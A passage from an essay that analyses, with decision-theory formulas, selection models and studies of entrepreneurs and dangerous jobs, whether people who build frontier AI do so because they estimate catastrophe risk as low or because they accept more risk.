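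| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a coefficient of 2, the planner who accepts a 4.9% risk for very fast growth accepts only 7.1% for unlimited wealth, because satisfaction has an upper limit. Jones starts from the estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. If death gives a satisfaction of 0 and today's average consumption is set to 1, a person with a coefficient of 2 gets a satisfaction of 7 − 1/c from consuming c. Her satisfaction is 6 at today's average and can never reach 7, however rich she becomes.

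Unlimited wealth would therefore add 1 to her satisfaction and death would remove 6, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 6), or 14%. But in Jones's calculation, ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI would deliver half of that gain anyway. This lowers the gain from AI, G, to 0.5 and raises the loss from death, L, to 6.5, so the threshold falls to 0.5/7, or 7.1%.

At a coefficient of 1 or below, satisfaction has no ceiling, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a coefficient above 1.

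Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because years gained and years lost are measured in the same units. Jones's planner discounts later years by 2% a year, half for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for the chance of dying. This makes a steady stream of satisfaction worth 50 years' satisfaction today. If AI halves the death rate, the discount falls to 1.5% and the stream is worth about 67 years. The gain is a third of what extinction would take away, so the planner should accept a 25% risk even if AI makes nobody richer. This is why the cut-offs with a halved death rate are so close together for coefficients of 2 and 3.

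Caring more about the future doesn't necessarily lower the threshold either. Jones also considers a planner who cares so much about later generations that the discount rate is only 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with a halved death rate. With a coefficient of 2, unlimited consumption alone justifies a risk of 3.1%, but adding the lower death rate raises that to 91%. The figure is so high partly because Jones makes the odd assumption that births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler case without this assumption, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. A planner who weighs all generations equally would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

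These results also depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people consider extinction much worse, so their cut-offs would be lower. He also leaves out the options of spending money on safety or waiting until the risk has fallen.

If we leave out ordinary growth, the formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 29% risk of death for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes ten times the average would accept only 1.4%. Jones also notes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. In economic models of entrepreneurship, the rich often take more risks because they can better afford to lose money, but that reason doesn't apply to a risk of death. So if the wealthy founder of an AI company has a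 high threshold, the hope of consuming more is unlikely to explain it, unless he has very little aversion to risk. The hope of a longer life or fame, a grand vision of the future, or indifference to other people would explain it better.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom argues mainly from length of life, though he also expects life after superintelligence to be much better. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease will kill him before long. Bostrom's 97% limit on acceptable risk comes from expecting 40 more years of life without the operation and 1,400 after a successful one.

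Ordinary risk aversion lowers that threshold only slightly. If we treat the two lifespans as certain, the same risk aversion that lowered the coin-flip threshold from 50% to 40% lowers this one only from 97% to 93%, because the potential gain is so large.

Impatience matters much more. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom calls medium, the shorter life expectancy is worth about 18 years and the longer one about 33, so the threshold falls to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the threshold rises back to 72%. A builder with a threshold this high could have an average attitude to gambles and believe in rejuvenation medicine.

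The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Once Bostrom allows for safety research, even someone with a very high threshold often does better by waiting. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with it. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with it. So someone willing to accept a large risk can still support a pause.

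Bostrom also finds that people should prefer different launch times depending on how much they have to lose. Those who are old, ill or poor have the most reason to hurry, either because they may not live to see a later launch or because they have little to lose from an earlier one. A healthy, well-paid thirty-year-old engineer has less reason to hurry than almost anyone, so if she is in a rush, her own life expectancy is probably not the main reason.

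Critics have objected mostly to what the calculation counts. Häggström complains that it includes only people alive today and measures their well-being when it should use their preferences. He suspects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to bet everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another says the surgery analogy ignores the wishes of the patient, who may want his children to be happy or the world not to end.

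Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the narrow focus on existing people as the correct view overall, but thinks it may be one component of a better one. He adds that someone can work out the pros and cons of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. Another commenter defends the narrow focus by arguing that most people live by it, since they have fewer children than ever and vote mainly on matters that affect people now alive. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, participants also did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

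Neither side has shown what risk most people would accept. Häggström's 1% is a guess, and having few children is weak evidence about whether someone would gamble with the survival of the species. But the critics are right that the result depends on giving no weight to people who don't exist yet. Someone who reasons this way may be generous to every living person, but her threshold under the entry rule is high partly because she leaves out losses to future people.

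### "It will be built anyway"

Cal gives catastrophe a 20% chance and would accept no more than 5%, so he declined to build frontier AI. He could still take a job at an AI company, without changing either number, if he came to believe that other people would build it without him.

Let q be the probability that someone else builds it if he stays out, and suppose for now that the risk p is the same whoever does. His salary and status depend on joining, so we take them out of G and call them B. If he joins, he can expect (1 − p)G − pL + B. If he stays out, he can expect q[(1 − p)G − pL], because the technology may arrive without him. So he joins when

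(1 − q)[(1 − p)G − pL] + B > 0

If q is zero and there is no private benefit, this is the original entry rule. For Cal, the part in square brackets is −3.00G, an expected loss. But if he is 99% sure that others will go ahead, only a hundredth of that loss depends on him, so he enters for any private benefit above 0.03G. If he is certain that others will go ahead, he enters for any private benefit.

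In practice his work might also make the technology more or less dangerous. Suppose it is certain to arrive, with a risk of p₀ if he stays out and p₁ if he joins. The change he causes is Δp = p₁ − p₀. Each bit of probability that moves from success to catastrophe costs him the G he would have had and the L he suffers instead, so he joins when

Δp < B/(G + L)

The formula no longer includes the overall risk, p, so he can think catastrophe 90% likely and still join if he thinks his own contribution to it, Δp, is small enough. If he expects to make the company safer, Δp is negative, and he might join even if he disliked the work and took a pay cut. A low estimate selects him, as in the low-estimate channel, but it is an estimate of Δp rather than p, and he may have no appetite for risk.

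Even a small Δp can be too large for someone who counts the risk to other people. If an engineer raises the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, the added risk to her own life is equivalent to losing about $100, valuing a life at $10 million. Across eight billion people, the same increase means 80,000 deaths on average. If she valued each of those lives at $10 million, a private benefit of $1 million would justify joining only if Δp were below about one in 80 billion. (This is crude, since it applies an American figure to the whole world and leaves out any good her work might do.) So a selfish person who says "it will be built anyway" is more or less right that her joining hardly matters to her. Someone who cares about other people needs the much stronger belief that whoever took the job in her place would do at least as much harm.

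She might well be right, since a company that loses one engineer usually hires another. But the argument doesn't extend to the whole workforce. A thousand engineers could each truthfully say that resigning alone would change nothing, even though the company would have to stop if they all resigned. The belief that others will build it is also partly self-fulfilling, because people who act on that belief help to build it.

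It is hard to know how many people in AI really reason like this. Musk has given a version of the argument for starting his own company. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the argument contains some truth but doubts that it is the main motive at most AI companies. The book's website says that researchers now tell worried parents that China would otherwise get there first, a reason people did not give when OpenAI began. It adds that anyone who truly expected both outcomes to be horrible would at least bring up an international treaty.

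That suggests a way to tell Cal from Ben once both have joined. Ben, who accepts risks of up to 33%, wants the technology at the current odds and would vote against an enforceable worldwide ban. Cal would vote for the ban, even though he would lose his job. Saying so in an interview requires no sacrifice, so his answer would be stronger evidence if he had also done something to bring a ban about.

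## How the two channels add up and turn into each other

Ann, Ben and Cal are invented examples that keep the two channels separate. Real people vary in both their estimate of the risk and their threshold, and many would enter frontier AI with a somewhat low estimate and a somewhat high threshold. Economists' standard method for working out what such a group looks like goes back to A. D. Roy, who asked in 1951 whether the best hunters in a community would hunt and the best fishermen would fish. Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, describes the modern version, in which each worker has two skills and takes whichever job pays her more.

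### Selection on two traits

Let x be the log-odds of a person's risk estimate p, and y the log-odds of her threshold t. Log-odds rise with probability, so the entry rule p < t becomes x < y. Suppose that across everyone who could build frontier AI, x and y are normally distributed with standard deviations σx and σy, and that they are independent, so that knowing someone's estimate says nothing about her threshold. The gap y − x then has a standard deviation of

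σ = √(σx² + σy²)

Let c be the average x minus the average y, divided by σ. It measures how far the average person is from building. The share of people who build is 1 − Φ(c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and compared with the whole pool

builders' average x is lower by λσx²/σ

builders' average y is higher by λσy²/σ

The factor λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), where φ is the height of the bell curve. *Roy Model Simple Case* explains λ as the average of a standard normal variable among draws above the cut-off, and uses the same formula for Mexican workers deciding whether to move to the United States.

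The variances appear because builders have a wider gap between y and x than other people, and each trait contributes to the extra width in proportion to its share of the gap's variance. If everyone had the same threshold, σy would be zero, and builders' wider gap would come entirely from their lower estimates.

In an invented example, the typical potential builder puts the risk at 10% and would accept a risk of up to 1.2%, where "typical" means the average in log-odds, converted back to a probability. The standard deviation in log-odds is 2 for estimates and 1 for these thresholds, so about two-thirds of potential builders have estimates between 1.5% and 45%, and about two-thirds have thresholds between 0.4% and 3.2%.

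The average x is −2.20 and the average y is −4.41, so the average person is 2.21 short of building. The standard deviation of the gap is √5, or 2.24, so c is 0.99, about 16% of people build, and λ is 1.52. The builders' average x is lower than the pool's by 1.52 × 4/2.24 = 2.71, at −4.91, or about 0.7%. Their average y is higher by 1.52 × 1/2.24 = 0.68, at −3.73, or about 2.3%.

Builders put the odds of catastrophe at about a fifteenth of the typical person's estimate, while the odds they would accept are only about twice as high. Their low estimates mostly explain why they build, because people disagree more about the risk than about how much of it to accept. If everyone accepted the same level of risk, 13% of people would still build, compared with only 1.3% if everyone gave the same estimate of the risk.

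Swapping the two standard deviations reverses this (second row of the table). The same share of people build, but the typical builder puts the risk at 5.3% and would accept 15%.

| Standard deviation of x | Standard deviation of y | Correlation | Share who build | Builders' typical estimate | Builders' typical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 16% | 5.3% | 15% |
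| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 20% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

### When the two traits go together

The last three rows drop the assumption of independence. If σxy is the covariance of x and y, which is positive when people with higher estimates also tend to have higher thresholds, the formulas become

builders' average x is lower by λ(σx² − σxy)/σ

builders' average y is higher by λ(σy² − σxy)/σ

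and σ² is now σx² + σy² − 2σxy.

Risk estimates and thresholds could plausibly be positively correlated in AI, because people who expect the technology to become extremely powerful may see both a larger danger and a larger prize than people who think it is mostly hype. People with low estimates would then tend to have low thresholds too. At a correlation of 0.5, the builders in the example have exactly the same typical threshold as everyone else. At 0.8, they are more cautious than everyone else and build only because they think the risk is tiny.

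Heckman shows the same reversal using this example's variances, 4 and 1. With a covariance of 0.5, the people who choose the second job are better at it than average, and with a covariance of 1.9 they are worse. He also proves that the reversal can't happen to both traits at once. Under the entry rule, this means that builders as a group may have unusually high estimates or unusually low thresholds, but not both.

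Looking for this correlation among the builders themselves would be a mistake, because selection creates a correlation there. In the first row of the table, estimates and thresholds are unrelated in the pool, but their correlation among the people who build is about 0.58, since anyone who builds despite a high estimate must have a high threshold. A survey of AI companies could therefore find that the most worried employees are also the boldest, even if worry and boldness are unrelated in the population. The builders would also agree with one another about the risk more than outsiders do, since selection cuts the standard deviation of their estimates from 2 to 1.2.

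Nobody knows most of the formula's inputs for real AI builders. The formula needs two averages, two standard deviations and a correlation, all for the people who could have become builders, and it isn't clear who those people are. Researchers have surveyed risk estimates, but few people have stated a threshold. Surveys may also exaggerate how much estimates vary between people, because the same person might say 5% on Monday and 20% on Friday depending on her mood. The formula would then attribute too much of the selection to low estimates. It also doesn't cover people who join because they think others will build AI anyway, since they compare a different pair of numbers.

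### Liking a technology can change both numbers

There is some evidence for a negative correlation. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who see more benefit in an activity or technology tend to see less risk in it. The pattern held under two different measures, and Alhakami and Slovic linked it to a person's overall evaluation of the activity or technology, which seems to influence both judgements.

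*Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) notes that this result puzzled researchers for a long time. One would expect risk and benefit to rise together, if only because people have little reason to keep doing something dangerous and useless.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues) attributes the pattern to affect, the quick feeling that a thing is good or bad. When people judged hazards under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit became stronger. In a further experiment, also described in *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami, 2009), people received information designed to make a technology seem more or less appealing overall, and their judgements of both risk and benefit changed accordingly.

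Under the entry rule, a larger expected benefit means a larger G and so a higher threshold. If the same warm feeling about AI lowers a person's p and raises her t, then x and y are negatively correlated, as in the third row of the table. More people build than if the traits were independent, and those who build have higher thresholds. The two channels then partly share a cause, so there may be no clear answer to which one led a person to build.

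Feelings can also change after someone joins. An engineer who works with a technology every day, among friends who admire it, may come to like it more, and her estimate of the risk could fall even though she has learned nothing about the danger. Ben, who joined because he badly wanted the prize, could end up estimating the risk at 1%, as Ann does.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Believing that AI will be very powerful raises estimates of both its risk and its benefits, which works against the pattern, and the two effects could cancel out. It is also unclear what people mean by their answers. Someone who rates pesticides as "high risk" may be saying that she dislikes pesticides. An AI builder who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe may likewise be saying, in part, that he approves of AI.

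### How workers come to believe a dangerous job is safe

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), by George Akerlof and William Dickens, is the best-known economic account of how a person's beliefs can change after she takes a risk. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am sensible" and "I do a job that could kill me". According to a short summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, the paper describes workers who take hazardous jobs for the higher wages, then convince themselves the jobs are safe and so don't buy the safety equipment on offer.

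The model assumes that people care how their beliefs make them feel, have some control over those beliefs, and keep a belief once they adopt it. In the first of its two periods, workers know the true risk and choose between a safe job and a hazardous one that pays more. Those who take the hazardous job then either go on believing the truth, which is frightening, or persuade themselves that the job is safe. In the second period, equipment that prevents accidents comes on sale, and these workers buy it only if they still believe the job is dangerous.

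Suppose the danger costs a worker the equivalent of $1,000 a year (as in the roofing example), the fear costs her another $800, and the equipment costs $400.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes on believing the truth | $1,000 danger, $800 fear | $400 equipment | $2,200 |
| She comes to believe the job is safe | $1,000 danger | $1,000 danger | $2,000 |

She is $200 better off deceiving herself. The false belief saves her $800 of fear and costs her $600, because in the second year she faces a $1,000 danger that she could have removed for $400. In general, self-deception leaves people better off when the fear it removes is worth more than the protection it leads them to give up.

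She therefore takes the job if it pays more than $2,000 extra over the two years. A law that made everyone buy the equipment in the second year would cut her total cost to $1,400, since she could enjoy her false belief in the first year and be safe in the second. This is roughly why Akerlof and Dickens thought safety laws could help workers like her, though she would think the law wasted $400.

The worker knew about the risk when she took the job, and she took it because her threshold for acceptable risk was high. Someone who interviewed her a year later would hear a low risk estimate and wrongly conclude that she had taken the job because she thought it was safe.

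An engineer at an AI company could lose less by deceiving herself than this worker does. The worker's false belief costs her $600 because she can protect herself and doesn't. An engineer who thinks her own conduct barely changes the odds of catastrophe has almost no protection to give up, so even a little discomfort could be enough to change what she believes about the risk.

But people outside the company face the same risk, which complicates the comparison with them. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, cite Akerlof and Dickens for the claim that people underestimate dangers they believe they cannot avoid. A teacher can't avoid an AI catastrophe either, so she has much the same reason to put it out of her mind. The engineer also bears responsibility for the risk, so if Akerlof and Dickens's mechanism makes builders calmer than everyone else, the cause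 is more likely to be guilt than fear.

The evidence on ordinary jobs is mixed. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) cites Akerlof and Dickens on well-educated employees who worked with hazardous chemicals and significantly underestimated the risks. It also cites COVID-19 research in which employees' beliefs about whether it was safe to return to work tended to match what they wanted to do. This suggests that beliefs can shift before a decision as well as after it. A researcher with a very attractive offer from an AI company may start to see the risk as smaller before she accepts it.

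Viscusi's *Job Safety*, on the other hand, found that among 496 workers, those in industries with more injuries were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. So workers don't simply deny dangers they can see, although they could all underestimate the danger by half and still rank the industries correctly. People in AI also can't learn about extinction risk the way workers learn about injuries, by seeing colleagues get hurt.

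People's thresholds can also rise after they enter the field. Yang (2025) reads Akerlof and Dickens as saying that people in high-risk industries may gradually become desensitised and care less about safety rules, which is a change in t more than in p. He compares this to how people who have agreed to a small favour become more willing to grant a large one. An engineer might join when the systems are weak and she puts the risk at 1%, then stay as her estimate climbs to 3% and then 10%, although she would have refused the job at 10% on the first day. She joined because her estimate was low, but her threshold has since risen. Economists have looked for similar changes in people who start businesses.

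### Separating change from sorting

Some of the psychology behind these accounts is disputed. *The Igon Value of Cognitive Dissonance* (2009), a post on the academic blog Organizations and Markets, reports an argument by the Yale economist Keith Chen. He argues that the results of nearly all the experiments claiming to show that choices change people's preferences are statistical artefacts, because choices also reveal preferences people already had.

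Suppose someone seems to like three sweets, A, B and C, equally, but has a slight order of preference that nobody has detected. She picks A over B, which leaves three possible orders: ABC, ACB and CAB. C beats B in two of them, so if we then offer her B or C, she would take C two times out of three without having changed her mind. Yet it looks as though rejecting B has made her like it less.

The same problem arises on a larger scale at AI companies, where employees' low risk estimates may be a result of joining or may be what led them to join. *Type Indeterminacy*, a theoretical paper that treats the safety-equipment example as two choices in a row, suggests a test. It compares workers who choose between a risky and a safe job with workers who have the risky job imposed on them. The first group includes everyone who had the choice, whichever job they took.

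Counting everyone matters because sorting moves people between jobs without changing what they would do. Suppose 60 out of 100 workers would use safety equipment. If 40 of the 100 take the risky job, perhaps only 10 of those 40 would use it. The job may seem to have made them reckless, but the other 50 workers who would use it are in the safe job, so the total is still 60. If the total falls to 45, some workers have become less willing to use it.

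The same check would work on risk estimates. In the first row of the table above, builders typically put the risk at 0.7% and people who stay out put it at 16%, but the average across both groups, taken in log-odds, is still equivalent to 10%. If that average dropped after people chose their careers, and no news had reassured everyone in the meantime, the work itself would be a plausible cause.

### What a low estimate from a current employee reveals

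Suppose a survey finds that employees of AI companies typically put the risk at 0.7%. The first row of the table gives that result if employees' estimates don't change after they join. The second row also gives it if employees join with a typical estimate of 5.3% and then persuade themselves that the odds of catastrophe are about an eighth of what they first thought. The typical survey answer would be the same, but the typical employee would accept a risk of 2.3% in the first case and 15% in the second.

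How much we can learn from one employee's risk estimate about why she joined depends on how many people change their minds after joining. In another invented example, half of all employees joined because their estimates were low and half because their thresholds were high. Nine in ten of the first group still give low estimates. If one in ten of the second group now gives a low estimate too, an employee who gives one has a 90% chance of having joined because she thought the risk was low. If six in ten do, the chance is only 60%, not much above the 50% we would assume without knowing her estimate.

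If she is sincere, her answer does show that she isn't knowingly running a large risk now. It also helps predict what she will do next, since she is unlikely to ask for precautions against a danger she doesn't believe in. As with Ann, it doesn't show the highest risk she would accept. A statement she made before she had any prospect of the job would be better evidence of why she joined.

A current employee's high estimate reveals more than a low one, because self-persuasion pushes estimates down. With six in ten of the high-threshold group now giving low estimates, there is an 80% chance that an employee who gives a high one joined with a high threshold. She may instead have become worried after joining, or believe that AI will arrive whatever she does, so it is still worth asking her when she formed her estimate and why she stays.

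## What studies of entrepreneurs and dangerous jobs have found

Economists have long asked whether entrepreneurs are unusually optimistic or unusually willing to take risks. Either trait could explain why people start businesses even though the financial rewards look poor for the risk. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) studied American venture-backed founders, who accept a below-market salary in return for a share of the company. Åstebro and colleagues report that the founders' shares were ultimately worth nothing in almost three-quarters of these companies. A few very large successes raised the average payoff to several million dollars. Even so, Hall and Woodward calculate that someone with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 and less than $700,000 would have been better off in a salaried job.

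In an invented example, Hana, Ida and Jon each have $500,000 in savings. A job would leave each of them with $900,000 after a few years. A start-up has a one-in-four chance of paying $20 million and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payoff is $5 million.

| | Coefficient of risk aversion | Chance of success she or he expects | Certain wealth as good as the start-up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
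| Hana | 2 | 25% | $660,000 | takes the job |
| Ida | 1 | 25% | $1,270,000 | starts the company |
| Jon | 2 | 50% | $980,000 | starts the company |

A gamble that pays $5 million on average is worth only $160,000 more to Hana than her savings. Ida accepts the same gamble because she minds risk less, and Jon accepts it because he thinks success is twice as likely as it is.

Hall and Woodward conclude that start-ups attract people with lower risk aversion, more savings, a preference for running a company and optimistic beliefs about their products. The payoffs alone can't show which of these matters most, so other researchers have tried to measure the traits directly.

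### How much risk founders tolerate

The best evidence that founders tolerate more risk than other people comes from Norway. *Risk tolerance and entrepreneurship* (Hvide and Panos, 2014) used investment data for 400,000 people and treated share ownership as a sign of risk tolerance. People who held shares were about 50% more likely to start a firm later. Their firms also did worse, with about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets. This fits the theory that people who mind risk less will go ahead with less promising ideas.

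Optimism could produce much the same pattern. Someone may own shares because she expects them to rise, and found a weak company because she expects it to do well. Hvide and Panos report no support for behavioural explanations or for hidden wealth. The case against wealth looks fairly strong. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Santos, who also studied Norway, found that greater wealth makes new firms more profitable, but the shareholders in Hvide and Panos's study founded less profitable ones. Optimism is harder to rule out, because people's investments depend on their beliefs as well as their tastes.

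Experimenters can avoid this problem by stating the odds. If everyone knows that a lottery pays out half the time, people who choose differently should differ in their appetite for risk. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) compared the choices of 700 chief executives from the Yangzi delta in China with those of a control group of 200, using real money. The executives took no more risk than the control group, whether or not they knew the odds, but they were more willing to compete with other people and to trust them.

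All the executives ran firms with at least ten employees, so their companies had survived and grown. If bold founders tend to build weaker firms, as they seem to in Norway, many of the boldest may have gone out of business before anyone could test them. Hvide and Panos avoided this problem by using records of people's investments from before those people founded a firm.

Xu and Ruef (2004), in *The myth of the risk-tolerant entrepreneur*, also studied founders early, using a survey of 830 Americans who were starting a business and 431 who were not. The survey offered three imaginary ventures: a 20% chance of a $5 million profit, a 50% chance of $2 million, or an 80% chance of $1.25 million. Each is worth $1 million on average, so someone who cared only about the average would have no preference among them.

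After adjusting for age, sex, wealth and other characteristics, the founders' odds of choosing a safer venture were about 40% higher than other people's. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the answers had no financial consequences. Xu and Ruef suggest that founders mostly want independence and personal fulfilment, so they take only as much financial risk as they need to keep the business going.

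None of the three ventures could cost a respondent money she already had, so the question couldn't detect loss aversion. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, measured loss aversion separately from risk aversion among 2,288 people in the Netherlands: 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 other employees. They measured risk aversion by having people choose between a 50% chance of €300 and certain sums from €25 to €250. For loss aversion, they let people accept or refuse bets with an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10. Ordinary risk aversion should hardly matter with stakes this small, so people who refused a favourable bet presumably did so because they disliked losing.

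Participants also rated their own willingness to take risks. The table reverses that rating so that a higher number always means more caution, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Self-rated caution | Safe choices when the lottery offers only gains | Safe choices when the lottery can lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurs | 3.10 | 5.03 | 4.77 |
| Managers | 3.69 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Employees | 4.20 | 5.78 | 5.29 |

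Entrepreneurs and managers had similar risk aversion, but entrepreneurs were less loss-averse than either of the other groups. Koudstaal and colleagues confirmed the difference in loss aversion in a second experiment with 1,931 people, which compared the price people would accept for a bread tray they owned with the price others would pay for it. A wide gap suggests that people dislike giving up what they own, and the gap was narrowest among entrepreneurs.

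Lower loss aversion raises a person's acceptance threshold, so this is evidence for the risk-appetite channel, but the effect is small. Entrepreneurs and managers differ by only about 0.12 standard deviations in the lottery with losses.

The comparison group also matters. Entrepreneurs and managers were both clearly less risk-averse than ordinary employees. Owners of incorporated firms, who may be more ambitious than other people who work for themselves, were less risk-averse than both employees and managers. So Koudstaal and colleagues' main finding is compatible with some founders being unusually bold, even compared with managers.

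### Why self-descriptions and paid choices disagree

Entrepreneurs rate their own willingness to take risks about 0.6 standard deviations higher than employees do, but the gap is less than 0.3 in either lottery. The correlation between people's self-ratings and their choices in the gains-only lottery is only 0.17. Studies that ask people about risk therefore tend to find that entrepreneurs are more willing to take it than employees, while studies that pay people based on their choices often don't.

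Part of the explanation is that people use the word "risk" more broadly than economists do. Koudstaal and colleagues found that self-ratings reflected loss aversion and dislike of unknown odds as well as risk aversion. An entrepreneur who minds losses less than a manager could truthfully call herself a risk-taker, even if both would make the same choice between a certain €125 and a coin flip for €300.

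Founders may also describe themselves as they think founders are supposed to be. Koudstaal and colleagues said less about the study's purpose in their second experiment and got the same results, so this is probably not the main reason.

Self-ratings may also mix beliefs about the odds with taste for risk. Someone asked whether she generally takes risks will probably think of real decisions, such as leaving a job or buying a house, whose odds she had to judge herself. If she is an optimist, she will remember taking chances that looked good to her. The lottery question states the odds, so it is the better test for separating p from t.

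But lotteries are also imperfect measures of risk aversion. Koudstaal and colleagues paid only one in 62 of the entrepreneurs and managers and one in 196 of the employees, and a person may treat €300 very differently from her life savings. A lottery that measures risk aversion badly could miss a real difference between the groups.

People who rate themselves as more willing to take risks are more likely to become self-employed. Hochmuth, Merz and Prettenthaler (2025), in *Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Entrepreneurship, and Wealth*, found 1,087 moves from a job into self-employment in a German survey of the same people each year. Each extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risks raised an employee's chance of making this move by 0.15 percentage points. That is not trivial, because fewer than 1% of working-age people become self-employed in a typical year.

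This estimate uses each person's average rating over the whole survey, including years after the move. When Hochmuth and colleagues counted only moves for which they had a rating from the year before, the coefficient fell from 0.21 to 0.12, meaning that an extra point raised the odds of moving by about 13% instead of 23%.

The drop could mean that people become bolder, or start to describe themselves as bolder, once they work for themselves. Koudstaal and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Brachert and Hyll as evidence that a person's occupation can change her answers to this kind of question. They accept that their own entrepreneurs may have become less loss-averse after starting their businesses. But an answer from a single year is a noisier measure than an average over many years, and noise alone would shrink the coefficient. The German figures therefore can't show how much of the drop comes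 from changed attitudes. The smaller coefficient is still well above zero, which suggests that some of the difference in boldness exists before people start working for themselves.

### What founders expect

Founders who expect to do well may be right, so their expectations are not a reliable measure of optimism. Puri and Robinson (2007), as described by Åstebro and colleagues, instead compared how long people expected to live with what actuarial tables implied. They found that more optimistic people were more likely to be entrepreneurs. Extreme optimists were also more likely to make risky or imprudent financial choices, which is a reason to doubt that share ownership measures only a taste for risk.

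Robinson and Puri's later study, *The Economic Psychology of Entrepreneurship and Family Business* (2013), measured optimism, risk tolerance and enjoyment of work separately. It measured risk tolerance by how much financial risk people said they would take, and counted a plan never to retire as a sign of enjoying work. American entrepreneurs were more optimistic than wage earners and enjoyed their work more, but were only modestly more willing to take risks. Owners of family businesses were also more optimistic and enjoyed their work more, but they were no more tolerant of risk than wage earners.

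People who had inherited their businesses were no more optimistic than people without one, and they were less tolerant of risk. If running a company made people optimistic, heirs should be optimistic too, so this suggests that optimism comes first and leads people to found companies. The evidence is not conclusive, because heirs may differ from founders in other ways, including wealth and upbringing.

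Founders seem to be most optimistic about their own companies. In a survey of 3,000 entrepreneurs that Åstebro and colleagues cite, a third rated their chance of success at ten out of ten, yet they gave much lower odds to similar businesses. Founders can be more realistic than the public about new businesses in general. In Xu and Ruef's study, founders expected 57.7% of new businesses to close within five years, while other people expected 48.9%. About two-thirds actually closed.

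*Can Optimism Solve the Entrepreneurial Earnings Puzzle?*, by Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto, cites another sample of Americans starting businesses, 48.8% of whom saw no chance that their own venture would close within five years. This figure and the earlier one come from different surveys, so they don't describe the same people. But together they look like the behavior of Van den Steen's agents, who judge other people's projects soberly and overrate the ones they have chosen.

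An experiment by Camerer and Lovallo (1999) shows how this kind of confidence can lead people to compete. Students decided whether to enter a market in which their earnings would depend on their rank among the entrants. That rank depended on chance in one version and on a trivia quiz in the other. Significantly more students entered when they expected the quiz to decide. They predicted that too many people would enter, but each seems to have thought she would be among the best. A general taste for gambling can't easily explain the difference, since both versions were risky.

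Students in a laboratory may not behave like founders, though. Holm and colleagues ran a similar game with their Chinese executives, who entered more readily than the control group when success depended on skill. But on average the executives didn't overrate their performance more than the control group did, so they may have entered because they liked competing. A field full of rivals could attract people for the same reason, whatever they believe about their chances.

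Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2014) tried to rule out overconfidence as an explanation. They gave students and executives with entrepreneurial experience lotteries that, like start-ups, offered a small chance of a very large prize. They set the odds themselves, so nobody could win through skill, and told everyone what the odds were. Their findings suggest that people chose these lotteries because of general optimism, rather than because a large prize was worth disproportionately more to them.

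That result complicates the case for using lotteries to measure risk appetite. An optimist may hear that she has a 5% chance of winning and still feel that she will probably be lucky. If so, even a bet with stated odds doesn't fully separate how much risk she will accept from how likely she thinks she is to win, and experimenters mistake some of her optimism for risk appetite.

Optimism also seems to keep people going after bad news. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) studied 820 Canadian inventors who had paid a centre to assess their ideas. Of those the centre advised to stop, almost a third kept spending money and half kept spending time on their ideas, and they gained little or nothing from it. The more optimistic inventors were more likely to persist. Inventors who overrated their own knowledge on a quiz were not significantly more likely to persist, which suggests that general optimism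 mattered more than a high opinion of themselves.

People who are more optimistic than others are sometimes right. A study of monthly Swedish surveys from 1996 to 2009 found that entrepreneurs were more optimistic about the national economy than other people and forecast it more accurately. The American entrepreneurs in Xu and Ruef's survey were closer to the truth than the public because they were more pessimistic. In both cases the entrepreneurs knew more about the subject, so a difference in beliefs between insiders and outsiders can't by itself show who is wrong.

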